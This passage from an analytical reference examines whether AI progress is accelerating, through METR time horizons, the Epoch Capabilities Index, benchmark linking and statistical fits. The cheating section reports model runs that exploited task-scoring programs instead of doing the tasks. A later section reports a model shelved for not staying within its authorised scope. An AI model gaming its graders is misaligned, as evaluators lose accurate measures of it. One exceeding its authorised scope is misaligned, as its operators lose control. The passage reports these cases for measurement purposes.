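The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6 but hardly more trustworthy, because both extend well beyond the longest task in the set. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

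Suppose that progress sped up from three doublings of the time horizon a year to six. After about five months, new models would be 1.35 doublings above the old trend, which is half the width of the Mythos interval. Until then, a single reading of that precision would usually be compatible with the old rate, even if the old trend were known exactly. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks and so share part of the error. A lead researcher on the original time-horizon paper, writing for METR, makes this point but still sees little sense in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

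### Modelling choices at the edge of the task set

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep slopes had made all the curves a little too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so the trend looked steeper than it was. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress.

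A METR researcher then tried other reasonable choices and reported the results in a research note. These choices affected Opus 4.6 most, since it was the model closest to the upper limit of the task set. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a human less than 15 minutes. When the researcher replaced those failures with successes in one test, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under METR's formula, a strong model should almost never fail very short tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. Without them the curve is steeper, which raises the 80% horizon and lowers the 50% horizon.

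One remedy is to assume that all models share the same slope. In the note's tests on tasks held out from the fit, this version predicted success better than any other, including METR's standard one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) repeated the comparison in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found the shared slope better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is a little over 8 hours.

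The choice of tasks matters even more. METR has published about 15% of its tasks. Leaving these out changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but it reduced Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from four machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.5 had averaged 25% and Opus 4.6 averaged 96.5%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation, so the improvement was probably real. But the four tasks largely determine how fast progress appears to be. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months apart. With all the tasks, the horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours between them, a doubling time of about two months, which looks like a dramatic acceleration. On the private tasks alone, if Opus 4.5's horizon stays about where it was, the doubling time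 is between four and five months, which looks like the existing trend.

Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest only because somebody overestimated them, so the longest tasks are likely to be shorter than their labels. This inflates the horizons of models that can do them. To estimate the effect, the researcher added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes with the private tasks alone. The difference between 12 hours and 5 hours 20 minutes is more than a doubling, or almost five months of progress. The method is rough, and the researcher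 warns against relying on the exact numbers.

All these estimates lie within METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, and METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But the corrections mostly shift the estimates in the same direction, and they grow with the model's capability. The adjustment for noisy task lengths, for example, made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. A bias that appears only in the last few models can be mistaken for an acceleration, because both bend the end of the curve upward.

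The long-run trend is much less sensitive. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths, using code written almost entirely by AI. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that shifts every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, but one that grows with task length could. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short. METR reports a related worry from Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks, most of which have no human timings, could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

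### Cheating and longer tasks

METR's June 2026 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on a judgement, this time about how to count runs with cheating, such as exploiting the program that scores a task instead of doing the task. Depending on that choice, the result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The range covers more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress.

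Cheating has a large effect because the curve is shallow. With Opus 4.6's slope, raising the success rate on 12-hour tasks from 50% to 60% doubles the horizon, so reclassifying one run in ten at that length could also double it. The two higher values also lie far beyond METR's longest task, and METR did not consider the figures robust. Depending on whether analysts chose 11.3 or 270 hours, they would conclude that progress had stalled since February or accelerated sharply.

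Other task sets have run into the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well the model does when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra came so close to the top of the task set that its horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour, a range of almost three doublings. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a certain level, even when it can't show by how much. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and Astra is very probably past that already.

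The obvious remedy for a ceiling is harder tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks used to measure the original horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less and that METR must now build much longer ones. Building them takes time. As of early October, METR's chart had no logged update since May 8, when Mythos Preview was added, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the models with no published horizon. METR attributes such gaps to limited capacity.

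The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues raises the ceiling with longer tasks, though its title still describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But the human times for the new tasks are estimates, and timing enough people to check such estimates would be slow and expensive for very long tasks.

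The update's open-ended tasks can miss progress at the bottom of the scale instead. In one, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models could improve a great deal at this kind of work before scoring above zero.

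## Replaced benchmarks and uneven scales

Single benchmarks saturate quickly, so researchers build long series such as the ECI by linking many benchmarks through models tested on more than one. Some errors in these links look just like a change in the rate of progress. Even with perfect links, researchers have to choose the units, and progress that is steady in one set of units can accelerate in another.

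### How shared models join two benchmarks

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 10% on a new one, and both have a slope of 0.2 per index point. By the ECI's formula, the model's capability is 11 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 11 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 22 points harder. The ECI can then place a later model tested only on the new benchmark on the same scale as earlier models.

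Ho and colleagues joined all their benchmarks at once, using scores collected by Epoch AI. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which use a consistent setup, and others came from outside sources, which generally don't. They dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link the benchmarks. This left 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

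The fit estimates 255 numbers: a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to reduce the squared differences between predicted and real scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. Two of the numbers can be set arbitrarily, because adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, at 0 and its slope at 1. That leaves about five scores for each number to be estimated. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, and the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. Using other benchmarks as the anchor changed the estimates very little.

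The current ECI uses a Bayesian version of the method, which also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Its anchors are two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, instead of a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that their values have no uncertainty and that every other model's interval is relative to them. The gain between the two models is therefore always 20 points. If new data suggested a larger gain between them, the index would show less progress before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and after GPT-5.

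### Errors that all later models share

Ordinary noise affects each model separately, but an error in joining two benchmarks affects every model that depends on the join. If the estimated difficulty of the new benchmark is wrong, the estimates for all those models shift up or down together, which puts a step in the series. If the estimated slope is wrong, the distances between them stretch or shrink. For example, if the true slope is 0.2 and the fit gives 0.16, gaps in capability come out 25% too large, and steady progress of 15 points a year looks like almost 19 after the join. In the earlier example of 24 models, a mid-record change of 3.3 points a year was large enough to be detected reliably, so this error would usually be mistaken for an acceleration. More releases measured on the same scale would make the false result more significant.

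To see how well shared models determine a slope, suppose two benchmarks each have 100 questions and a slope of 0.2, and the new one is 15 points harder. Each benchmark gives scores between 10% and 90% over a range of about 22 points, and the two ranges overlap by only 7. If ten models are spread evenly over the overlap, chance in the choice of questions alone gives the ratio of the two slopes a standard error of nearly 30%. The frontier passes through the overlap in less than six months, so many of the ten have to be cheaper models that never set a record. These models add no points to the frontier series, but they help link the benchmarks it is built from. The real fit benefits from dozens of benchmarks overlapping at once, but it also has errors that this example leaves out, such as differences between evaluation setups.

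Difficulty is hardest to estimate for new benchmarks. A score of 2% puts a model 19 points below the benchmark's difficulty if the slope is 0.2, and 39 points below if the slope is 0.1. When nearly all the scores are low, it is hard to tell which slope is right. Ho and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is overestimated. An overestimate can make the first model that does well on such a benchmark look more capable than it is, until more good scores bring both estimates down. The end of the curve, where people look for a recent acceleration, would then look too steep for a while. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, but this rule does not screen benchmarks.

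The method also assumes that what is hard for one test-taker is hard for all of them. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives an extreme example of this assumption failing. The lab added groups of people to the fit as if they were AI models. With all benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts with PhDs. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which were hard for AI models, and the experts had taken difficult science tests. After the lab removed eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AI, the fit put the groups in the expected order.

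AI models resemble each other much more than they resemble people, but the choice of benchmarks still affects their scores. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports ECI scores of 159 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5 in July 2026. On software engineering benchmarks alone, both scored 161. The two-point difference equals about seven weeks of progress at 15 points a year.

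Ho and colleagues checked how much their trend depended on the choice of benchmarks by refitting the scale a hundred times, each time leaving out a random share of them. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64, so the average rate is fairly robust. But a test for acceleration compares two rates, each estimated from only part of the record, and these can change considerably from one fit to the next even when their average barely changes.

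### How new editions revise old values

The index drew on 41 benchmarks in June, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and 59 by September 2026, according to its *Included benchmarks*. Because the index is fitted to all the data together, new results can change a model's index value even if nobody has retested the model. These revisions can be small. OpenAI's o1 went from 142.3 in one of Epoch AI's tables to 142.7 in a later one, well within its 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7. Even so, a test for acceleration that barely passes the threshold on one edition of the index may fail on the next.

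Refitting does avoid the worse problem of mistaking a change of tests for a change in progress. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, issued three versions of its index within about a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, 57 and 53 on the three versions in order, and GPT-6 Astra scored 61, 55 and 53. The scores fell because the company had added harder tests and removed one that was saturated. If someone plotted each model's score as first published, the change of tests would look like a collapse in progress.

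Corrections to a benchmark can matter more than additions. In the earlier example of FrontierMath Tier 4, the extreme case was that about two fifths of the original problems were impossible to get right. Epoch AI's index uses nearly the same assumption, with a 40% error rate for the old Tier 4, and rescales the scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100%. An AI system's score of 48% in May 2026 would then count as 80%, and the apparent speed-up after May would shrink from more than threefold to about 1.5-fold.

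### The end of SWE-bench Verified

Sometimes a series has to end because people no longer trust the test. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in August 2024. In February 2026, it said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

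The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass their tests, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. That limit would lower the best models' scores, while having seen problems in training would raise them. We can't tell from the scores alone which effect was larger, so the last part of the series could be too flat or too steep.

Evaluators also changed how they ran the benchmark. gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that Epoch AI retested models that February with a new setup and got different scores, and it cautions that some of the apparent improvement may come from the setup. A chart that combines the old and new results would therefore mix scores from two setups, even though the questions are the same.

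SWE-bench Verified was still among the ECI's benchmarks in September 2026. Keeping it leaves known errors in the fit, but dropping it would remove links between models tested on it and on other benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates noise separately for each benchmark, which gives erratic scores less weight but can't remove a bias that all the leading models share.

### Acceleration depends on the scale

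The scale's units pose a deeper problem, which better data would not solve. In the invented example below, the time horizon doubles every four months. The last column shows the share of one-hour tasks each model would complete, assuming the shallow success curve METR found for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Month | Time horizon | Doublings since the start | One-hour tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
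| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 60% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 69% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3 | 77% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 | 84% |

Progress accelerates when measured in hours, is steady when measured in doublings, and slows down when measured in tasks completed. All three measures rank the models in the same order, so we can't use the ranking to decide which is right.

In general, let y be the reading on one scale and z = g(y) the reading on another, where g is any smooth function that always rises. The slope on the new scale is g′(y)·y′, and its rate of change is

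z″ = g″(y)·(y′)² + g′(y)·y″.

If y follows a straight line, y″ is zero, but z still accelerates wherever g curves upward, so any claim of acceleration depends on the scale used.

The ECI's units come from its S-shaped curve. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that on this curve, a rise from 27% to 88% on a benchmark counts for three times as much as a rise from 27% to 50%. The data hardly favour this curve over others. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the S-curve, and predicted held-out scores about equally well. Lewis thinks the choice between such curves matters little for the broad shape of the trend. He is more worried by the assumption that benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the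 models. He compares the problem to putting tests for different school years on one scale. Depending on the method, children's progress seems to speed up or slow down as they get older, and little evidence shows which is right.

The time horizon has natural units, but they may not be units of capability. Lewis notes that if capability were proportional to the horizon, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon, would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. He finds a logarithmic scale more plausible because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. This is a reason to measure progress in doublings rather than hours, but it does not establish that every doubling is an equal step in capability.

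Lewis also suggests that changes in the scales could explain why both the ECI and the time horizon seem to speed up in 2024. Around that time, AI companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. The slopes of these benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the new benchmarks favour the particular strengths of the new models, the ECI now gives those strengths more weight and will show faster progress. METR's task set is also uneven. The shortest quarter of its tasks are mostly single steps in software work, and most of the rest are longer projects. The share of tasks that models complete begins to rise faster at about the point where they move from single steps to longer projects.

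Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The ECI fit gives each benchmark its own slope, so steeper benchmarks alone should not distort the ECI. A real acceleration could also produce the same pattern. But if Lewis is right, the two series agree because they share a flaw.

### From human time to difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the time-horizon scale directly. Their paper of October 2026 uses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's standard formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for an AI model by the same amount. In the version with a shared slope, which they use as their baseline, the log-odds of success are

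A − b · log₂ t,

where A is the model's ability, t is the human time and b is the same for all models. Nguyen and Fithian replace log₂ t with f(log₂ t). The function f is a spline, a smooth curve made of several pieces, and they require only that it never falls. The data determine its shape, which then shows how human time converts into difficulty for AI.

The curve is nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a half-hour task is only slightly harder for AI models than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

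The second model gives every task its own difficulty, which human time predicts only on average. It also allows related tasks to be unusually hard or easy together, and repeated runs of one AI model on the same task to have similar results. If the baseline were right and the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but in the data 83% are. If the correlation between runs were 0.5, six runs would give less information than two independent ones.

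A more flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian compared predictions for tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both new statistical models did better than the baseline on all 12 scoring methods, which differ in how they penalise errors and how much weight they give to large families. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AI models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones all three fits were almost the same. The paper therefore gives little reason to revise the horizons of the newest AI models it covers.

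The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes does matter for reading the earlier trend. The frontier crossed most of it between March 2023, when GPT-4 was released with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, by which time Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about an hour. Suppose ability rises at a steady pace that normally doubles the horizon twice a year, and that going from 2 to 30 minutes takes only as much improvement as one ordinary doubling. The horizon would then double almost four times in six months before returning to two doublings a year. An analyst would see an acceleration followed by a slowdown, although ability had improved at the same pace throughout. If the analyst used those six months as the baseline, they could miss a real acceleration afterwards.

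METR's published chart seems to have largely escaped this distortion. Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability without converting them back into human time. After they adjusted only the zero point and the size of the unit, the result was almost identical to METR's chart (R² = 0.996). They attribute this to METR's straight-line formula, which draws on each model's results on all the tasks and so limits the effect of the flat stretch. The chart may therefore be closer to a measure of ability than of time. They also estimated abilities and difficulties without human times and added the times afterwards, which predicted success nearly as well as their two main models. They do not dispute the exponential trend, and they stress that release dates play no part in the fit.

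The flat stretch therefore does not convincingly explain a speed-up in METR's own chart. Lewis's explanation remains possible, because Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models assume that success falls off equally steeply with difficulty on short and long tasks. If long tasks separate strong AI models from weak ones more sharply, Nguyen and Fithian's ability estimates could have the same bend as METR's horizons.

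Difficulty could level off again beyond the longest current tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will keep rising in step with the logarithm of human time. If week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons would rise sharply once models could do the day-long tasks. A plot of each task's estimated difficulty against its human time would reveal the cause, but METR's formula would not.

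### Comparisons that survive a change of scale

An acceleration is more credible if it appears on several scales with different weaknesses. The ECI and METR's time horizons share models, and the time horizons are also one of the benchmarks in the ECI. Analysts could recompute the index without the time horizons, use only benchmarks from before 2024 for as long as those can still separate the leading models, or replace the S-curve with another shape. If an acceleration disappears under one of these changes, its size depends on an assumption that analysts can't confirm from the scores. Lewis thinks economic measures such as revenue may be the least bad alternative, because money has a meaning outside the test. But revenue also depends on prices and on how quickly customers adopt new products.

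If the rate of progress suddenly doubles, it doubles on every smooth rescaling of the scores. A rescaling g multiplies the rate by g′(y), which is the same just before and just after the break and so cancels out of the ratio. Smooth rescaling can therefore create or hide a gradual change in the rate, but not a sudden one. It is rarely possible to tell from a short record which kind of change it contains, and joining two benchmarks badly can also create a sudden change.

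Series that reach the same level at different times help to detect such joins. A flat stretch or a bad join lies at a particular level of the scale, so it should bend every series that passes that level. Cheaper models reach the frontier's old scores months later. If their curve bends at the same level as the frontier's did, the scale is the likely cause. If both curves bend on the same date but at different levels, the rate of progress probably changed. Companies' rates of progress can also be compared at the same level, because an uneven scale affects both equally there. If one company's models move through a given level twice as fast as another's did, the ratio is two on any smooth scale, provided both took the same tests.

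## How few frontier releases limit the evidence

Better tests would make each score more accurate, but only AI companies can add models to the frontier series. Epoch AI's search for a break in the ECI started with 149 models released over four years, but the fit used only the 17 that had outscored every earlier model. To see how much the result depended on particular models, Epoch AI repeated the fit on random resamples of the data, in which some models appeared more than once and others were missing. The middle 90% of results ranged from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

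Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because random resampling treats every model as separate evidence when many frontier models are closely related.

### Siblings and lineages

Epoch AI's edition of 1 September 2026 scores all models in a single fit, so it is the best dataset for examining the records one by one. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, companies set new records on 16 dates. On five of those dates, OpenAI released two models that both beat the old record: o1-preview and o1-mini, o4-mini and o3, and then GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each with a more expensive Pro version. Counting both models on each of these five dates gives 21 records instead of 16.

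The extra five add little information. If the errors of m models have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is only as precise as the average of

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. At a correlation of 0.8, a pair of siblings is worth about 1.1 models.

Models released months apart can be related too. OpenAI set the record on 12 of the 16 dates, and successive models from one company are likely to share training data and methods. If the index overrates all of a company's models by the same amount, the slope doesn't change. The slope becomes distorted when another company takes the lead or a company changes its methods. Anthropic holds the last of the 16 records, so if the index overrates Claude models by a point or two relative to OpenAI's, the curve bends upward at the end.

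### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose several companies release equally good models at about the same time, and the scores have independent, bell-curve errors. On average, the best of five scores will be 1.2 standard deviations above the models' true level, the best of ten 1.5, and the best of twenty 1.9. The frontier series consists of these best scores, so it tends to be too high.

A record is the highest of several noisy scores, so it tends to overstate the best model's ability. This bias doesn't affect the slope if the number of competing models stays the same, but a growing number makes the record rise faster than the models improve. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro runs from 156.1 to 161.2, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. With that much error, if the number of equally good models grew from five to twenty within a year, the best score would rise by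 about 1.1 points even if the models didn't improve. That is 8% of a year's progress at 14 points a year. The true effect is probably smaller, because models share part of their error.

Many new records beat the previous one by so little that noise could determine which model leads. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks, but it treats any increase in the score as a new record. The Decoder notes that the steps have become smaller as well as more frequent. Among the 16 records in the September edition, the median step is 2 points, and only o1-mini and o1 have 90% intervals that lie entirely above their predecessor's. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points in this edition but trailed it by 0.3 in an earlier one, so it set no record there.

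A lucky score distorts the trend most when there are few other scores. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1, while the June 2023 version of the same model scores 121.9. A running maximum stays at the March score despite the lower June one, and rises by only 1.4 points in the 13 months up to GPT-4 Turbo. If the true level of the March version was closer to 122, the rise was over 5 points, and progress stalled much less in 2023 than it appears to have.

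The small number of releases affects a widely quoted comparison from Epoch AI, which reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The second figure comes from ten records, starting with GPT-4. Refitting the other nine without GPT-4 gives a non-reasoning rate of 10.8 points a year, by this reference's calculation. Reasoning models then improve about 1.3 times as fast as the others, instead of more than twice as fast, so the low non-reasoning rate depends on one model. The Decoder calls GPT-4 "a genuine outlier at launch", but that is no reason to discard it, since it is the only record in the series from 2023.

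### Release dates and models held back

A company has a model for some time before the public does. If that delay never changed, the public record would be a late but otherwise faithful copy of progress inside the companies. A changing delay alters the slope. Let capability inside the companies rise at a steady rate r, and let L be the delay before release, both measured in years. The public slope is then

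r × (1 − L′),

where L′ is the change in the delay per year. If the delay grows from three months to six over a year, L′ is 0.25, and progress looks 25% slower than it is. At 14 points a year, the error is 3.5 points a year. In the earlier example of 24 models, a real change of that size in the middle of the record would have been large enough to detect reliably.

It isn't always clear which date to use for a model. Epoch AI's table lists o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, so o3 came either three days or four months after o1, depending on the date used. The December date has a problem, because the version people could test in April may have been better than the one OpenAI described in December.

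Some models never get a public date or a score. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview has a row in Epoch AI's table but no ECI score. The public series also lacks the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR saw.

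These gaps aren't random, because a company that worries about what its models can do is most likely to hold back the strongest one, which is also the most likely to set a record. The most recent public records are then too low, and a recent acceleration could be missing from them. If the company releases the model half a year later, the same progress appears as a late jump. More caution can therefore make progress look slower at first and faster afterwards, even if research continues at the same pace.

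### Four ways to prepare the series

Epoch AI prepared each series in four ways for its study of whether AI capabilities had accelerated. Each way reduces some of these biases but not others.

| Series | What it contains | Bias it reduces | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records on release | Every model that beat all earlier ones | Small, cheap models don't drag the trend down | Favours lucky scores, and busy periods count for more |
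| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants | Doesn't select for lucky scores, and leaves out most siblings | Includes models behind the frontier, and depends on how companies name their models |
| Daily maximum | The best score so far, for every day | Busy periods no longer count for more | More frequent releases look like faster progress |
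| Daily interpolation | A straight line from each record to the next | More frequent releases no longer look like faster progress | Still favours lucky scores, and most of its values are not measurements |

The daily maximum jumps at each new record and stays flat in between. If true progress is a steady 14 points a year and each record falls exactly on the trend, the daily maximum is below the trend by an average of half the progress between records. That shortfall is 3.5 points when records are six months apart and 0.9 when they are seven weeks apart. If releases become more frequent and the gap narrows from six months to seven weeks, the shortfall shrinks by 2.6 points, which an analyst could mistake for an acceleration. Interpolation removes the steps, but only by using each new score to fill in the months before anyone had measured it.

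Both daily series contain much less information than their length implies. The 16 record dates from April 2024 to June 2026 become 792 daily values. If an analyst treated these as independent measurements, the standard error would be about seven times too small.

Epoch AI avoids this mistake. It judges curves by how well they predict later scores. It then tests the ranking by leaving out one release at a time or, in the daily series, one block of days covering a tenth of the record. Any curve that beats the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials also counts as one of the best. With 20 releases or fewer, each trial is at least 5% of the total, so one release can decide whether another curve qualifies. Epoch AI describes the method as approximate, not a formal test.

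Its main conclusions were the same for all four series, which is good evidence that they don't depend on how the series were prepared. But the four series draw on largely the same models, so their agreement is only weak evidence that another few years of releases would show the same pattern.

### A worked fit to the ECI records

The fits in this part are this reference's own calculations, using only the best score from each of the 16 record dates in Epoch AI's September edition. The curve is the parabola from the earlier power calculations, y = a + bt + ct², where a positive c means acceleration and a negative c means a slowdown. The last column allows for the small number of records.

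| Records used | Number | c | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo) to June 2026 | 16 | −1.5 | 0.9 | −3.3 to 0.4 |
| September 2024 (o1-mini) to June 2026 | 13 | 1.3 | 1.2 | −1.5 to 4.1 |
| December 2024 (o1) to June 2026 | 12 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 7.3 |
| December 2024 (o1) to February 2026 | 9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | −3.6 to 9.4 |

The start date determines whether the fit shows progress slowing down or speeding up when the last model came out. In the fit that starts in April 2024, the rate of progress falls from about 19 points a year to about 12. In the fit that starts with o1, it rises from about 8 to about 20. The two fits share 12 records and end with the same model.

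The record score rose by 12.7 points between June and December 2024, as the first reasoning models appeared. It rose by another 12.4 points over the whole of the following year, and then by 7.4 in the next half-year, a rate of about 15 points a year. Progress therefore appears to slow down if the data start before the jump of late 2024, but to speed up somewhat if they start just after it.

When the series starts at o1, c is 4.1. Starting it three months earlier with o1-mini, as Epoch AI does for its own series of reasoning models, adds only one record but lowers c to 1.3, which is no longer significant. An analyst could defend starting at o1 because it was OpenAI's first full reasoning model.

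Under the feedback law from the earlier section, the fit from o1, taken at face value, implies that the slope will diverge within a few years. The time until divergence is the slope divided by 2c. In September 2025, the middle of the record, the fitted slope is about 14 points a year, which puts the divergence about 1.7 years later, in mid-2027. The same calculation from the end of the record, where the slope is about 20 points a year, gives late 2028. Under the same law, the fit from April 2024 implies no divergence.

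The significant result also depends on the last few releases. Without GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, c is 4.0 with a standard error of 2.2, which is not significant. Removing GPT-5.4 Pro as well gives the last row of the table, where the range includes both a marked slowdown and an acceleration twice that of the full fit. The result also loses significance if we remove only o1.

The estimates also depend on choices about individual models. If we count all 21 record-beating models instead of one per date, the fit from April 2024 gives a c of −1.8 with a standard error of 0.8. That would be a statistically significant slowdown, but it appears only because models released on the same date count as separate evidence. If we use the December 2024 date for o3 in the fit from o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer sets a record, and c rises from 4.1 to 6.3.

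GPT-6 Astra set a new ECI record in September 2026, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. Its score of 167 comes from a later edition of the index, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Adding it changes c to −0.9 (standard error 0.7) for the series from April 2024 and to 3.5 (standard error 1.0) for the series from o1. The second estimate is now more clearly significant, but the two still have opposite signs. The new score is also consistent with a steady trend. Epoch AI's straight line for reasoning models, fitted to records up to June, gives 165.3 for early September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8, which is as wide as seven months of progress.

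The standard errors in the table are calculated for a fixed start date, so they understate the uncertainty. The estimates for the three start dates differ by up to 5.6, which is several times the largest of their standard errors, even though they share most of their data. An analyst with no reason to prefer one of these start dates would need to consider all three ranges, which together run from −3.3 to 7.3.

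## Simulated accelerations: how soon a known speed-up is found

Researchers can measure how often a test gives the right answer by running it on artificial data, where they decide whether and when to plant a speed-up. The real record can't be used for this because nobody knows whether it contains an acceleration. Ho and colleagues tested their benchmark-linking method, an early version of the ECI, on artificial data. In a public summary, they say they can "reliably" detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. According to the full paper, but not the summary, the same test also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of the records that contained none.

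### The artificial record

The simulation covers ten years, such as 2020 to 2030, and contains about 600 models with random release dates. Each model's true capability follows a straight-line trend over time, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 units on the paper's scale. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that scale and 20 points above it on the ECI, so the standard deviation is about 1.2 ECI points. On a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, the trend becomes steeper by a set factor.

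The simulation also includes 30 benchmarks. Their difficulty starts half a unit above the models' capability and rises at the models' original rate throughout. Each model is tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discards scores below 5% or above 95%. The detection program estimates the capabilities and difficulties from the remaining scores alone. It then applies the two-segment test described earlier to the frontier models and reports an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes passes a threshold.

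The paper's main text and appendix differ on some settings. The main text describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, and a narrow scenario in which 25% of models accelerate. The appendix gives 2.5 and 5 times, and 10% of models. It also gives the simulated trend as the observed rate of 0.55 units a year, but its example of 3.5 units in ten years works out at 0.35. By the earlier power formulas, a doubling from the slower rate would take about a third longer to detect. The appendix's equation also has no random error after the break. This may be a slip, but if the program followed the equation literally, every later model would lie exactly on the steeper line and the acceleration would be too easy to find.

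### What changed the detection time

With the baseline noise and all models accelerating, Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the pace of progress after two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became 4.1 times as long on average when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline.

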